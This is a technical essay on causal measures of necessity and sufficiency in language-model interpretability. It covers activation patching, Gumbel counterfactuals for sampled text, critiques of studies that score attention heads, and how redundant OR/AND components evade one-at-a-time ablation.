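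Finally, the estimates depend on which prompts are included. Dropping the pairs on which the model errs is reasonable, because PN already excludes clean failures and PS already excludes corrupted successes. But PNS covers all prompts, so dropping some of them changes it. Dropping whole pairs can also change PN, because a clean success is lost whenever the corrupted prompt in its pair doesn't produce a failure. A PN of 0.30 is exact for the 100 clean prompts the researcher ran, but if they are a random sample from a larger set, it has sampling error, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.39.

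### When the model samples its words

The discussion so far has covered only the logits. In ordinary use, a model draws each word at random according to its probabilities, so the prompt no longer determines the outcome. Suppose that on one prompt the model outputs "is" with probability 0.8 when the head is intact and 0.3 when the researcher has noised it. Rerunning the prompt thousands of times will confirm both probabilities, but it will not give PNS, which also depends on how the random draws in the two runs correspond.

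Suppose the sampler draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. With the head intact, the model outputs "is" whenever u is below 0.8. Without the head, each of the following rules produces "is" with probability 0.3.

| Rule for the run without the head | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same u, "is" if u is below 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| A fresh, independent number, "is" if it is below 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
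| Same u, "is" if u is above 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 1 |

The range, from 0.5 to 0.7, is the same as in the trial with the same two probabilities. The patients' responses were facts that the trial could not reveal, but the sampler is software, and someone who knows its code and has saved the random seed can replay the same draw. The replay answers the question for that sampler, but another sampler with identical probabilities could give a different answer, so the result depends on the software as well as the head.

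Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, encountered this problem in medicine when they asked whether particular patients would have fared differently if a learned policy had chosen their treatment. They used a simulation where the same treatment can lead to different results. In their example, four possible outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, which an intervention changes to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A simple sampler lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a uniform number, and returns the outcome whose interval contains it. If outcome 2 occurred, the number lay between 0.25 and 0.5. With the same number, the intervention would have led to outcome 3 if the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The order is arbitrary, and no data could determine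 it. Outcome 3 is also an odd answer, since the intervention made it less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before.

They proposed a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such answers. If outcome i occurred, an intervention can change the outcome to j only if the intervention multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. In the example, outcome 2 could change to outcome 4, whose probability rises by a factor of 2.5, but not to outcome 3.

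The Gumbel-max method satisfies the condition. It adds an independent random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the largest total. If the random numbers follow the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below u is exp(−exp(−u)), the method picks each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Keeping the same random numbers and changing only the logits shows which token the method would have picked without the head.

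For an event with only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so PNS in the example is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, stability no longer guarantees monotonicity, and PNS can be a little higher than this difference. Suppose the wrong word is nearly always "are" without the head and "was" with it. The odds against "is" are then 7/3 without the head and 1/4 with it. Because these odds come from different tokens, both count towards the chance that "is" is sampled in both runs with shared Gumbel noise. That chance is 1/(1 + 7/3 + 1/4), or about 0.28, so PNS is about 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52. If the wrong word were the same in both runs, only the larger odds would count, and PNS would be 0.5 again.

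Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, extended the method to whole texts. They treat a language model as a structural causal model whose exogenous variables are the Gumbel numbers, one for each token at each position. With those numbers fixed, the model always produces the same text. They also show how to recover plausible numbers for an existing text. At each position, they first draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. They then draw every other token's total from its own shifted Gumbel distribution, truncated below the winning total. Subtracting the logits leaves the Gumbel numbers, which can then be used to run the altered model.

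One of their tests edits the weights of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, so that it places the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had put the museum in Paris, recovered the noise, and regenerated the sentences with the edited model. The Louvre was now in Rome in 54.6 per cent of them and still in Paris in the rest. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore about 0.55, the share of sentences saying "Paris" that would not have done so without the original weights. The edit also changed other words. Even sentences begun from unrelated Wikipedia text differed from their originals by 10 to 15 per cent in edit distance, because one changed token alters the context for every later token. Anyone who computes PN for generated text therefore has to specify which feature of the text is the effect.

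Gumbel noise is a convention with some arguments in its favour. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a choice among more than two options works by adding independent, identically distributed noise to each logit and taking the largest total, the noise has to be Gumbel. They also acknowledge that other mechanisms satisfy counterfactual stability and may give different counterfactuals. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) later uses recovered noise as an adjustable control over how closely generated student writing resembles a reference text. For a claim about a head, it seems safer to define the effect in terms of the logits, or to report the difference of 0.5 between the two success rates, which doesn't depend on how the draws are matched.

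### Are these really counterfactuals?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, would object to the whole procedure. They start from Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has associations on the first rung, the effects of interventions on the second, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case, on the third. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. They place the average shift that patching measures on the second rung and necessity on the third.

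Joshi and colleagues ask whether a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held the value it takes on "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps. Abduction infers the exogenous factors from what actually happened, action sets layer 5 to the new value, and prediction computes the output with the exogenous factors held fixed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, stresses that these steps define a counterfactual in a structural causal model. According to Joshi and colleagues, standard patching performs only the action step because it lacks the structural model that the other two require.

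This would be decisive for a patient, but it is hard to see what is missing for a deterministic forward pass. The researcher typed in the prompt, so there is nothing left to infer in the abduction step, and the prediction step is the rest of the forward pass, computed with the network's own equations. So if the patched run of the Eiffel Tower prompt ends in "Rome", the model would have answered "Rome". Mueller, who co-wrote the position paper, had earlier described neural networks as complete causal graphs. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) carries out all three steps on small networks.

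Joshi and colleagues come close to accepting this. They list "when does activation patching coincide with counterfactual conditioning in transformers?" as an open research question, and their coding scheme places patching on the third rung if the claim concerns one particular prompt. Patching and counterfactual conditioning coincide when there is no sampling and the result is recorded for each prompt.

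The objection does apply to studies that keep only the averages, because opposite effects can cancel, as they did in the coin bet. A model might succeed on 60 of 100 prompts both before and after noising. PN is 0 if noising changed no outcomes, but it is 30/60 = 0.5 if noising turned 30 successes into failures and 30 failures into successes. A study can support a claim on the third rung, rather than the second, by publishing the outcomes for each prompt instead of the average.

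In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of the method behind each claim with the rung that the claim's wording implies. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5 per cent) used wording from a higher rung than the method, and 23 of those were two rungs too high. The typical case was a patching result described with verbs like "encodes" or as "the circuit".

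The figure is fragile. Language models did the annotation, with some human oversight, and when seven models classified the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Their agreement on the rung of the wording was 0.56 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Excluding 12 gaps that rest only on a definite article or a conventional verb lowers the share to 47 per cent. The coding scheme also settles part of the dispute by rule, because it counts any claim of necessity based on ablation as a gap of one rung. It puts "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist for authors at the end of the same paper puts "X encodes Y" on the first. The researchers say that the study measures how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings are right. The study is therefore fair evidence that the field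 has no settled vocabulary, but it provides little evidence about whether claims of necessity are false.

### What a rerun leaves open

The reply does not fully answer the objection. Joshi and colleagues insist that a counterfactual must specify what stays fixed, and being able to rerun the network does not settle that. In an ordinary patched run, the researcher keeps the prompt fixed and recomputes every later component from the altered activation. The researcher could instead freeze some later components at their clean values, which is just as easy to compute and may give a different answer.

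Setting neurons directly to zero can create a pattern of activity that no input would produce. To avoid this, Bleher shifts the input step by step until the chosen neurons are silent, and lets the unchanged network compute everything else. This method keeps all the equations but changes the input, whereas patching keeps the input and overrides one equation. The two methods can give different answers to whether the output would have changed if these neurons had been silent. Pearl's definition of PN holds the context fixed, so it corresponds to patching.

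A high PN for one head also does not show that it is the only mechanism, because the PNs of different components need not add up to 1. The match and the oxygen, for example, each had a PN of 1 for the same fire. Likewise, a head that restores the behaviour on 70 of 100 corrupted prompts may be one of several that would each do so. To show that only one set of components produces a behaviour, a researcher would have to test the alternatives, and most networks have far too many sets to try them all.

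Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used. PN can shift considerably when the mix of prompts changes, even if the network's behavior on each kind of prompt stays the same. Suppose that a head has a PN of 0.1 on one sentence template and 0.9 on another, and that three-quarters of the clean successes in the test set come from the first template. The overall PN is then 0.3, but it would be 0.5 if the clean successes were divided equally between the templates.

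*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing on families of prompts held back from the original search and adding control runs that patch in unrelated states. The controls help identify flips that almost any disturbance would have caused. If noising the head flips 30 of 100 successes and a patch from an unrelated prompt flips 28, the PN of 0.30 is still correct for the corrupted value, but it is poor evidence that the head carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Reporting PN separately for each template would show whether it differs between them. Researchers can also check a new template by rerunning the network on it.

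## Studies that score components by necessity and sufficiency

Two studies from 2026 score attention heads by necessity and sufficiency. One estimates a bound on PNS from recorded activations, without intervening on the heads. The other intervenes on the heads and averages the changes in log-probability. Neither counts the prompts on which the outcome changes. Researchers who explain predictions by input features use "necessity" and "sufficiency" for still other quantities.

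### CausalDetox and its bound

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the attention heads responsible for toxic text so that they can steer those heads. They define PN, PS and PNS as Pearl does. They consider it infeasible to compute PNS exactly because that requires observing counterfactuals, so they adapt a lower bound on log PNS from earlier work.

Wang and Jordan (2021; a different Wang) had developed the bound for another problem in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*. They wanted a learned representation of an image to capture features that determine its label. They use PS to distinguish these features, such as a dog's face, from features that merely tend to appear in the same photographs, such as grass. They use PN to penalise redundant features, such as the dog's four legs when the representation already includes its face. They had a single set of labelled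 images and no altered copies for annotators to relabel, so they needed a quantity they could calculate from observational data.

In CausalDetox, zᵢ is the output of one head on text i, and yᵢ is 1 if the text is toxic and 0 if not. A further vector cᵢ summarises whatever else about the text affects many heads at once. A linear model predicts the label as β₀ + β·zᵢ + γ·cᵢ, with leftover variance σ². Write aᵢ for β·(zᵢ − average z), the head's part of the prediction, and gᵢ for γ·(cᵢ − average c), the part due to the shared factors. The head's score is then

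score = (1 / 2σ²) × Σᵢ (aᵢ² + 2aᵢgᵢ)

The term aᵢ² is large when the head's output moves the prediction far from its average. The term 2aᵢgᵢ raises the score when the head and the shared factors push the prediction in the same direction, and lowers it when they push in opposite directions. Dividing by 2σ² favours heads whose model fits the labels closely. Since a² + 2ag = (a + g)² − g², the sum is the variation in the full prediction minus the variation due to the shared factors alone. The score therefore measures how much the head adds to a linear prediction of the label.

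The vector cᵢ comes from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Wang and colleagues train it on head activations and use the 32 numbers it produces for each text as a proxy for confounders such as topic and style. Without this proxy, a head that only tracks a topic on which many texts are toxic could get a high score. But the proxy is computed from the activations, so it may capture part of what the head does, or miss something in the prompt that affects several heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if it misses confounders, the selected heads may not be the true causes.

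As printed, the formula can't be a lower bound on log PNS, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero and, without the confounder term, this score is never below zero. Suppose 50 of 100 texts are toxic and a head accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in the labels. Then σ² is 0.16, the sum of aᵢ² is 9, and the score is about 28. Entering every text twice would double the score. Terms missing from the printed formula may explain the positive scores. If those terms are the same for every head, leaving them out doesn't change the ranking, but nobody can convert the score into a probability without them.

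A more serious difficulty is that Y labels the text the model reads, not the text it goes on to write. Overwriting a head cannot change a label that an annotator has already assigned, so under Pearl's definition every head has a PNS of zero for that label. Wang and Jordan avoid this problem because they treat intervening on a feature as altering the image itself. Under the same interpretation, the CausalDetox score concerns whether rewriting the text to change the head's activation would also change the label. A head could then score well by recognising toxic text while having no effect on what the model writes.

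### What the selected heads did

Wang and colleagues scored every head in four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each with about 1,024 heads. They kept the top 36 in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-7B, the top 18 in Vicuna-7B and the top 5 in Mistral-7B. While the model generated text, they added to each selected head a vector pointing from its average activation on toxic sentences towards its average on non-toxic paraphrases. The main baseline, inference-time intervention, steers in the same way but selects heads by the accuracy of a probe, a linear classifier trained on each head's activations. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 1. These are the averages on sentences derived from the ToxiGen dataset:

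| Model | No steering | Steering the heads with the best probes | Steering the heads with the highest PNS scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.121 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.173 | 0.152 |

Across three datasets, the PNS heads gave the lowest toxicity in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Toxicity was 0.011 to 0.053 lower than with the probe heads, a difference often smaller than the reported spread between the two folds of the data. Two of the researchers also rated 60 outputs per method without knowing which method had produced them. The average rating was 0.184 for the PNS heads and 0.203 for the probe heads, a difference of about one output in 60.

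The ranking seems useful for choosing where to steer. In a separate test on LLaMA-3-8B, steering vectors computed from similar examples cut toxicity by 31 per cent when applied to the PNS heads and by 2 per cent when applied to random heads. However, pushing a head's activation in a new direction can change the output even if the head was not causing the toxicity.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing necessity in their masking experiment, which removed the outputs of the heads ranked highest by PNS in LLaMA-3-8B, without steering. Average toxicity fell from 0.250 to 0.233 with 6 heads removed and to 0.209 with 36. Removing 36 heads ranked by probe accuracy lowered it only to 0.239 and more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to the model. If these averages were shares of toxic outputs, the 36 PNS heads would have a joint PN of at least (0.250 − 0.209)/0.250,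 or about 0.16. PN would equal 0.16 if masking never turned an acceptable output toxic, and would be higher if it sometimes did. The exact value could be calculated from the results for each prompt.

Wang and colleagues did not run a corresponding test of sufficiency. Their dataset pairs toxic sentences with non-toxic paraphrases, so a researcher could run one by copying the selected heads' activations from a toxic sentence into a run on its paraphrase and checking whether the continuation becomes toxic.

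### What the bound saves

Observational bounds are useful when counterfactual data are hard to obtain. *Seeking the Sufficiency and Necessity Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2024) cites this difficulty in computing PNS. Even bounds that also use experimental data have been criticized as too wide, according to *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024). But researchers who can record a head's activations can usually overwrite them too. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about interventions on a trained model's inputs in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*. Researchers can evaluate the model's responses directly, which leaves only the error from using a finite sample. For a head, they can rerun the model with the same prompt (and the same random draws, if the model samples its words) without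 an autoencoder.

The bound saves computation. Wang and colleagues report that scoring all the heads takes 6 seconds, while training a probe on each takes 27 seconds. They call this a sevenfold speedup, but the ratio is 4.5. Both methods first need the activations, which take about an hour to extract on one graphics processor. The unmodified model takes 1.35 seconds to respond to one prompt. At that speed, removing each of 1,024 heads in turn and generating text for 50 prompts would take about 19 hours, although batching the prompts would shorten this considerably.

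The two approaches also work well together, with the observational score as a quick way to shortlist heads and interventions on those heads to obtain PN and PS. Testing only the 36 highest-scoring heads, one at a time on the same 50 prompts, would take about 40 minutes. However, the shortlist may omit heads that matter for the output but carry little information about the label.

### Heads that retrieve internet addresses

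Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention heads in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, where "network" refers to the internet. Each prompt contains a record with a website's domain name and IP address, followed by a question whose answer the model can copy from the record. They tested five models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 128 to 1,152 candidate heads each.

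They began by setting each head's output to zero at every position and measuring the average fall in the log-probability of the answer's first token. The 50 heads with the largest falls went on to patching, with a control prompt that contains the same record but asks for the website's category. The two patching scores for a head are

N = log p(answer on the retrieval prompt) − log p(answer on the retrieval prompt, with the head's output from the control prompt)

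S = log p(answer on the control prompt, with the head's output from the retrieval prompt) − log p(answer on the control prompt)

Kadir and colleagues' formula for N replaces the head's own output with its value on the control prompt, only at the final position, although they describe N as the effect of removing that output. N is therefore a noising score and S a denoising score. N can differ from the effect of zeroing the same head in the initial screening.

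A head might matter for retrieval only because the model needs it to answer any question. To exclude such heads, Kadir and colleagues also measured the effect of zeroing each head on the category question, on a question about what "IP" stands for, and on a simple sum. A head's selectivity is its effect on retrieval minus its average effect on these three tasks. This adds information because PN for retrieval includes no such comparison. However, because the selectivity test uses an average, a head can pass even if it matters more for one of the other tasks than for retrieval. For example, a head with an effect of 1 on retrieval, 2 on the category question and 0 on the other two would pass.

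From the heads with positive selectivity they took the 20 with the largest N + S. They then discarded those whose activations led a linear classifier to confuse the vocabulary question with retrieval. Between one and nine heads per model remained. Patching all the remaining heads of a model together gave these results, in natural-log units:

| Model | Heads | N | S | S for the same number of random heads |
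|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | 0.103 | 9.35 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0.000 | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 0.020 | 2.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | 0.000 | 3.33 | −0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | 0.000 | 0.18 | −0.17 |

S is higher for the selected heads than for the random ones in every model, and also when the question is about two other fields added to the record. This is good evidence that the selected heads carry the answer, although it comes from only one run per model.

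As a check on the selection, Kadir and colleagues also built a set of heads greedily. Starting from the 30 heads with the largest effects in the screening, they repeatedly added the head whose removal did the most further damage, given the heads already removed. They stopped after ten heads, or sooner if the next one added less than 5 per cent of the first one's effect. This can find a head that single removals miss because another head does the same work. In every model the greedy set shared only three to five heads with the 20 from the main procedure, yet removing it was equally damaging. Neither list is therefore *the* set of responsible heads. (Searching over sets of components brings further problems of its own.)

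### From log-probabilities to PN and PS

N and S are computed from the runs that PN and PS require, but they measure the average size of a change, whereas PN and PS measure how often the outcome changes. Suppose the effect is that the model ranks the correct first token highest. An S of 9.35 means that the patch multiplied the token's probability by about 11,500. If that probability started at one in a million, it rose to only about 1 per cent, so PS can still be 0. An S of 1.22 means that the patch multiplied the probability by only about 3.4, but that could raise it from 20 to 68 per cent and make the token rank highest. A head with a smaller S can therefore have a larger PS.

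The table supports a firmer conclusion from N, which is that this head's PN on Qwen3-8B is practically zero when the control prompt's value is the replacement. The average log-probability of the answer was about −0.0001 before patching, and N rounds to zero, so the average after patching was no lower than about −0.0007. A token that is not the model's top choice has a probability of at most one half, so its log-probability is −0.69 or lower. Even one such prompt in a thousand would account for the largest fall that the rounding allows.

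A log-probability so close to zero can still fall without limit, although Kadir and colleagues suggest that it has little room to drop. Near certainty, however, it barely responds to changes in the logits. If a single rival token held the remaining probability, reducing the logit difference from 9.2 to 7.2 would lower the log-probability by less than 0.001. The logit difference would show that the head contributes to the answer, but PN would still be zero because the model gives the right answer without that contribution.

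Ranking heads by N + S can also give a different order from ranking them by PNS, because a large change in an improbable answer can outweigh everything else. With N as small as in the table, S would almost entirely determine the order. Ranking by PN + PS would give the same order as PNS when every clean prompt succeeds and every corrupted one fails, because PNS is then the average of PN and PS.

Kadir and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise retrieval prompts from the selected heads' activations, with an accuracy of 99.5 to 100 per cent. This accuracy measures only what a classifier can read from the heads, so the heads' effect on the output has to be tested separately. On Gemma-4-E4B, for example, the classifier recognised none of 200 prompts that asked for a different field of the record, its "time to live", yet patching the same heads raised the log-probability of the time-to-live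 answer by 2.54.

### Precision and recall under the same names

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, explain a model's predictions by factors, which are conditions that an input either meets or does not, such as an applicant's income exceeding some amount. They define

probability of sufficiency = P(outcome | factor)

probability of necessity = P(factor | outcome)

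They compare these to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts the outcome whenever the factor is present. The definitions are graded versions of logical necessity and sufficiency, and computing them from ordinary observational data involves no intervention. The invented counts below, for two heads that are each either active or inactive on 200 prompts, show how much the resulting scores can differ from Pearl's quantities.

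| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Active, model correct | 90 | 10 |
| Active, model wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Inactive, model correct | 10 | 90 |
| Inactive, model wrong | 90 | 100 |
| Correct answers lost by switching the head off | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong answers corrected by switching the head on | 0 of 90 | 5 of 100 |
| Sufficiency: Watson / Pearl | 0.90 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.05 |
| Necessity: Watson / Pearl | 0.90 / 0 | 0.10 / 1.00 |

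Head A detects a feature of the prompt that correlates with correct answers, but nothing later in the network uses it. Head B is active on only ten prompts, and the model would fail on all ten without it. Its recall is low because the model gets another 90 prompts right without it. Recall indicates how much of the model's success the head could explain, not whether the ten successes depended on it.

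Watson and colleagues acknowledge the difference and show that their framework can reproduce Pearl's quantities if the user builds the set of cases from counterfactual runs. They describe Pearl's necessity as the sufficiency of the negated factor for the opposite outcome. In the example of 100 matched pairs, pooling the noising and denoising runs recovers the PN of 0.30 and the PS of 0.70. Their own probability of necessity, the share of successes that come from denoising, is 0.50 on the same pool because 70 runs succeed in each direction. Watson and colleagues say this measure has no counterpart in Pearl's work.

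Chen and colleagues depart from the definitions in another way. They look for a region of inputs that produce a certain output, while inputs outside the region do not. To estimate PNS, they sample inputs inside and outside the region separately and multiply the two success rates. This assumes that the two outcomes are independent, but Pearl's PNS is the probability that both occur for the same case. On the 100 pairs, the model succeeds in 85 per cent of runs when the head has its clean value and fails in 65 per cent when it has its corrupted value. The product is 0.55, while the true PNS is 0.50. In both versions of Pearl's coin bet the product is 0.25, although PNS is 0.5 in one and 0 in the other.

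They also report PN and PS for 18 methods. Their PNS is close to the product of PN and PS, which suggests that their "PN" and "PS" are just these two rates. Using these rates on the 100 pairs would give a PN of 0.65 and a PS of 0.85, instead of 0.30 and 0.70. The rates cover all prompts, including those that would have had the same outcome without any intervention.

### Checking a reported score

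The meaning of a score depends on the outcome and on where the numbers come from. If the outcome is a label attached to the input, as in CausalDetox, the score describes what the component represents but does not show what the component makes the model do. A score calculated from unpatched runs needs an argument about confounding. Interventional success rates can also mislead if the researcher puts them into formulas that assume exogeneity.

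Interpreting a score from interventions requires knowing which prompt the network ran on, what value replaced the original activation and at which positions. "Removal" may mean zeroing the activation, as in Kadir and colleagues' screening, or swapping it, as in their necessity score. The denominator also matters, because a rate over all prompts, or over all successes, is not PN even if a study calls it that. A PNS estimate should use both outcomes for each prompt, and the study should include a control with random components.

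Averages of log-probabilities or toxicity ratings are still useful for comparing components. Readers could also calculate PN and PS if a paper added just the four counts that make up the two fractions.

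## Overdetermination: several causes that are each enough

An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes operate at once and each would have been enough alone. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. The rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have shattered it alone. Each throw has a PN of 0, because the bottle would still have broken without it. Yet it seems wrong to conclude that neither throw broke the bottle.

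PS describes the case better. When nobody throws and the bottle stays whole, adding Suzy's throw would break it, so her throw has a PS of 1. The two throws have a PN of 1 when treated as a single cause. Mueller borrows the example from the philosopher Ned Hall to argue that researchers who switch off components one at a time will miss those that independently produce the same effect.

### Mueller's argument

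The argument has three premises:

1. Trained networks contain many components that have similar effects at the same time.
2. The usual search removes one component at a time and keeps it only if the output changes by more than some threshold.
3. If two components have the same effect, removing one of them leaves the output almost unchanged.

The search therefore discards both components, and nobody knows how many others it has discarded, or of what kind.

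In support of the first premise, Mueller points out that all the neurons in a layer act on later components at once, so some of them probably have similar effects. Researchers can also prune a model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance. This evidence is limited because pruning shows only that a model can do without certain parts. Those parts may do nothing, whereas overdetermination requires each part to be enough by itself.

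The third premise depends on how the effects combine. Mueller imagines two neurons that each push a later component close to its maximum. When both are active, the component rises only slightly further, so removing either neuron changes little. But if the effects add up, removing a neuron always takes away its full contribution. A researcher then misses the neuron only if its contribution is below the threshold, or if they record only whether the answer changed.

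Removing components one at a time makes the search fast, but Mueller argues that it misses components systematically. A network may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and this search would miss the more redundant kinds. A narrow set of prompts can also make different neurons look interchangeable. For example, one neuron may detect geographical terms and another political terms, but both may raise the score of country names.

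### Two heads joined by OR and by AND

Suppose H₂ in the earlier three-head network now writes 3 on the clean prompt, as H₁ does. H₃ still writes 0.5, and all three heads write nothing on the corrupted prompt. If the constant b is −2, either H₁ or H₂ is enough to bring L above zero, so the two form an OR. If b is −5, success requires both, so they form an AND.

| | OR (b = −2) | AND (b = −5) |
|---|---|---|
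| L on the clean prompt | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| L after noising H₁ | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| L after noising H₁ and H₂ | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| L on the corrupted prompt | −2 | −5 |
| L after denoising H₁ | 1 | −2 |
| L after denoising H₁ and H₂ | 4 | 1 |
| PN of each large head | 0 | 1 |
| PS of each large head | 1 | 0 |
| PN and PS of the pair | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

When two heads feed an AND, noising either one makes it fail, which shows that the head matters. When they feed an OR, the researcher has to noise both, because either input alone keeps it working. In a denoising run, restoring one head is enough for an OR, but an AND needs both.

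Heimersheim and Nanda use the same contrast to explain why researchers need both directions of patching. In their example, A and B feed a component C, and only C connects to the output. If C computes "A and B", noising finds all three components and denoising finds only C. If C computes "A or B", noising finds only C and denoising finds all three. They suggest the AND pattern can appear in a transformer when a later head depends on an earlier one, and the OR pattern when heads work in parallel.

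With equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts, the combined score, PNS, is 0.5 for each large head in both columns. The researcher has to report PN and PS separately to show how the columns differ.

The labels also depend on which behaviour is being studied. If the OR network produces "is" when either head has its singular value, it produces "are" only when both have their plural values. Someone who treats "The managers" as the clean prompt would therefore call the same two heads an AND, even though the network hasn't changed.

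Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and injecting its activity where it is not. This finds the inputs of an OR and an AND, but it can miss other components that matter. Suppose three heads each write 2 on the clean prompt and b is −3, so that any two of them are enough. Noising one head leaves L at 1, and denoising one raises it only to −1. Each head therefore has a PN and a PS of 0, although the model cannot do the task without at least two of them.

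### Removing several components at once

Finding such a group requires joint interventions, and there are many to try. GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, like the one Kadir and colleagues ran on retrieval heads.

A circuit can reproduce the output on its own and still omit one of the causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this for a very small system. Two nodes each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing either node alone, or both, reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring small circuits leaves a tie between the two single nodes, and no preference that treats the nodes alike can break it. A denoising run, which sets one node to 1 while the input is 0, separates the candidates. The full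 system then outputs 1, but a circuit without that node predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every such run correctly. Without this test, we can conclude only that either pathway is enough.

When researchers remove components jointly, they often compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, removing either input of an OR doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the joint effect of 1 exceeds the sum of 0. Removing either input of an AND lowers the score by 1, and so does removing both, so the joint effect of 1 is less than the sum of 2.

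Two papers use the opposite convention and call a pair redundant when the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applies it to heads and MLP units in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the effect of removing both was about 1.8 smaller than the 7.6 expected from the separate removals. That would also happen if the heads fed the MLP units, because either removal would break the same chain. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of why models agree with users too readily, describes three heads as interchangeable backups because removing certain pairs had effects of 0.002 to 0.004, while the separate effects summed to 0.015 to 0.019. In each pair, the larger single effect must be at least half the sum, which is more than the joint effect. Once the head with the larger effect was removed, removing the other therefore undid some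 of the damage, whereas removing a backup would have added to it. The convention is correct for denoising, where restoring either input of an OR restores the behaviour and restoring the other adds nothing.

### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the contrast between OR and AND to label a circuit's edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who score regions of inputs.) The edges entering a component form an AND gate if the component needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each adds its own share.

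Their first corollary states that noising recovers every AND and ADDER edge but not every OR edge, while denoising recovers every OR and ADDER edge but not every AND edge. The reasoning for AND and OR is the same as for the two heads above. Both methods recover every ADDER edge because changing one always changes the sum. The proofs assume that the receiving component connects directly to the output, since gates in between could hide the effect.

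The second corollary concerns two standards for a circuit, faithfulness and completeness. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it has corrupted values, so the rest of the network must have a low PN. It is complete if removing it from the model badly damages the behaviour, so the circuit itself must have a high PN. The smallest circuit of either kind contains all the ADDER edges. The smallest faithful circuit also contains all the AND edges but only one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains all the OR edges but only one from each AND gate. A researcher who aims only for a small, faithful circuit will therefore drop all but one of the inputs to an OR gate.

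The outcome also depends on how the search works. Chen and colleagues consider a greedy search (ACDC), which deletes edges one after another; a learned mask (Edge Pruning), which adjusts all the edges together; and a gradient estimate (EAP), which approximates each edge's effect with all the others in place. According to their analysis, all of them find the ADDER edges, but they differ on the rest:

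| Search | With noising | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy or learned mask | All AND edges, some OR edges | All OR edges, some AND edges |
| Gradient estimate | All AND edges, no OR edges | All OR edges, no AND edges |

With noising, a greedy search deletes the first input it tests in a two-way OR gate because the other input is enough to preserve the output. It then keeps the second input because deleting both would change the output. Which input is kept depends on the search order or, for a learned mask, on the starting values. Chen and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads that each output 1. The next step takes the sum x of the two outputs and computes max(0, x − 1) for AND or 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR.

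To recover all three kinds of gate, they run the search in both directions. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To get a single combined circuit, they make each search method count both effects. ACDC, for example, deletes an edge only if the sum of its noising and denoising effects is below the threshold.

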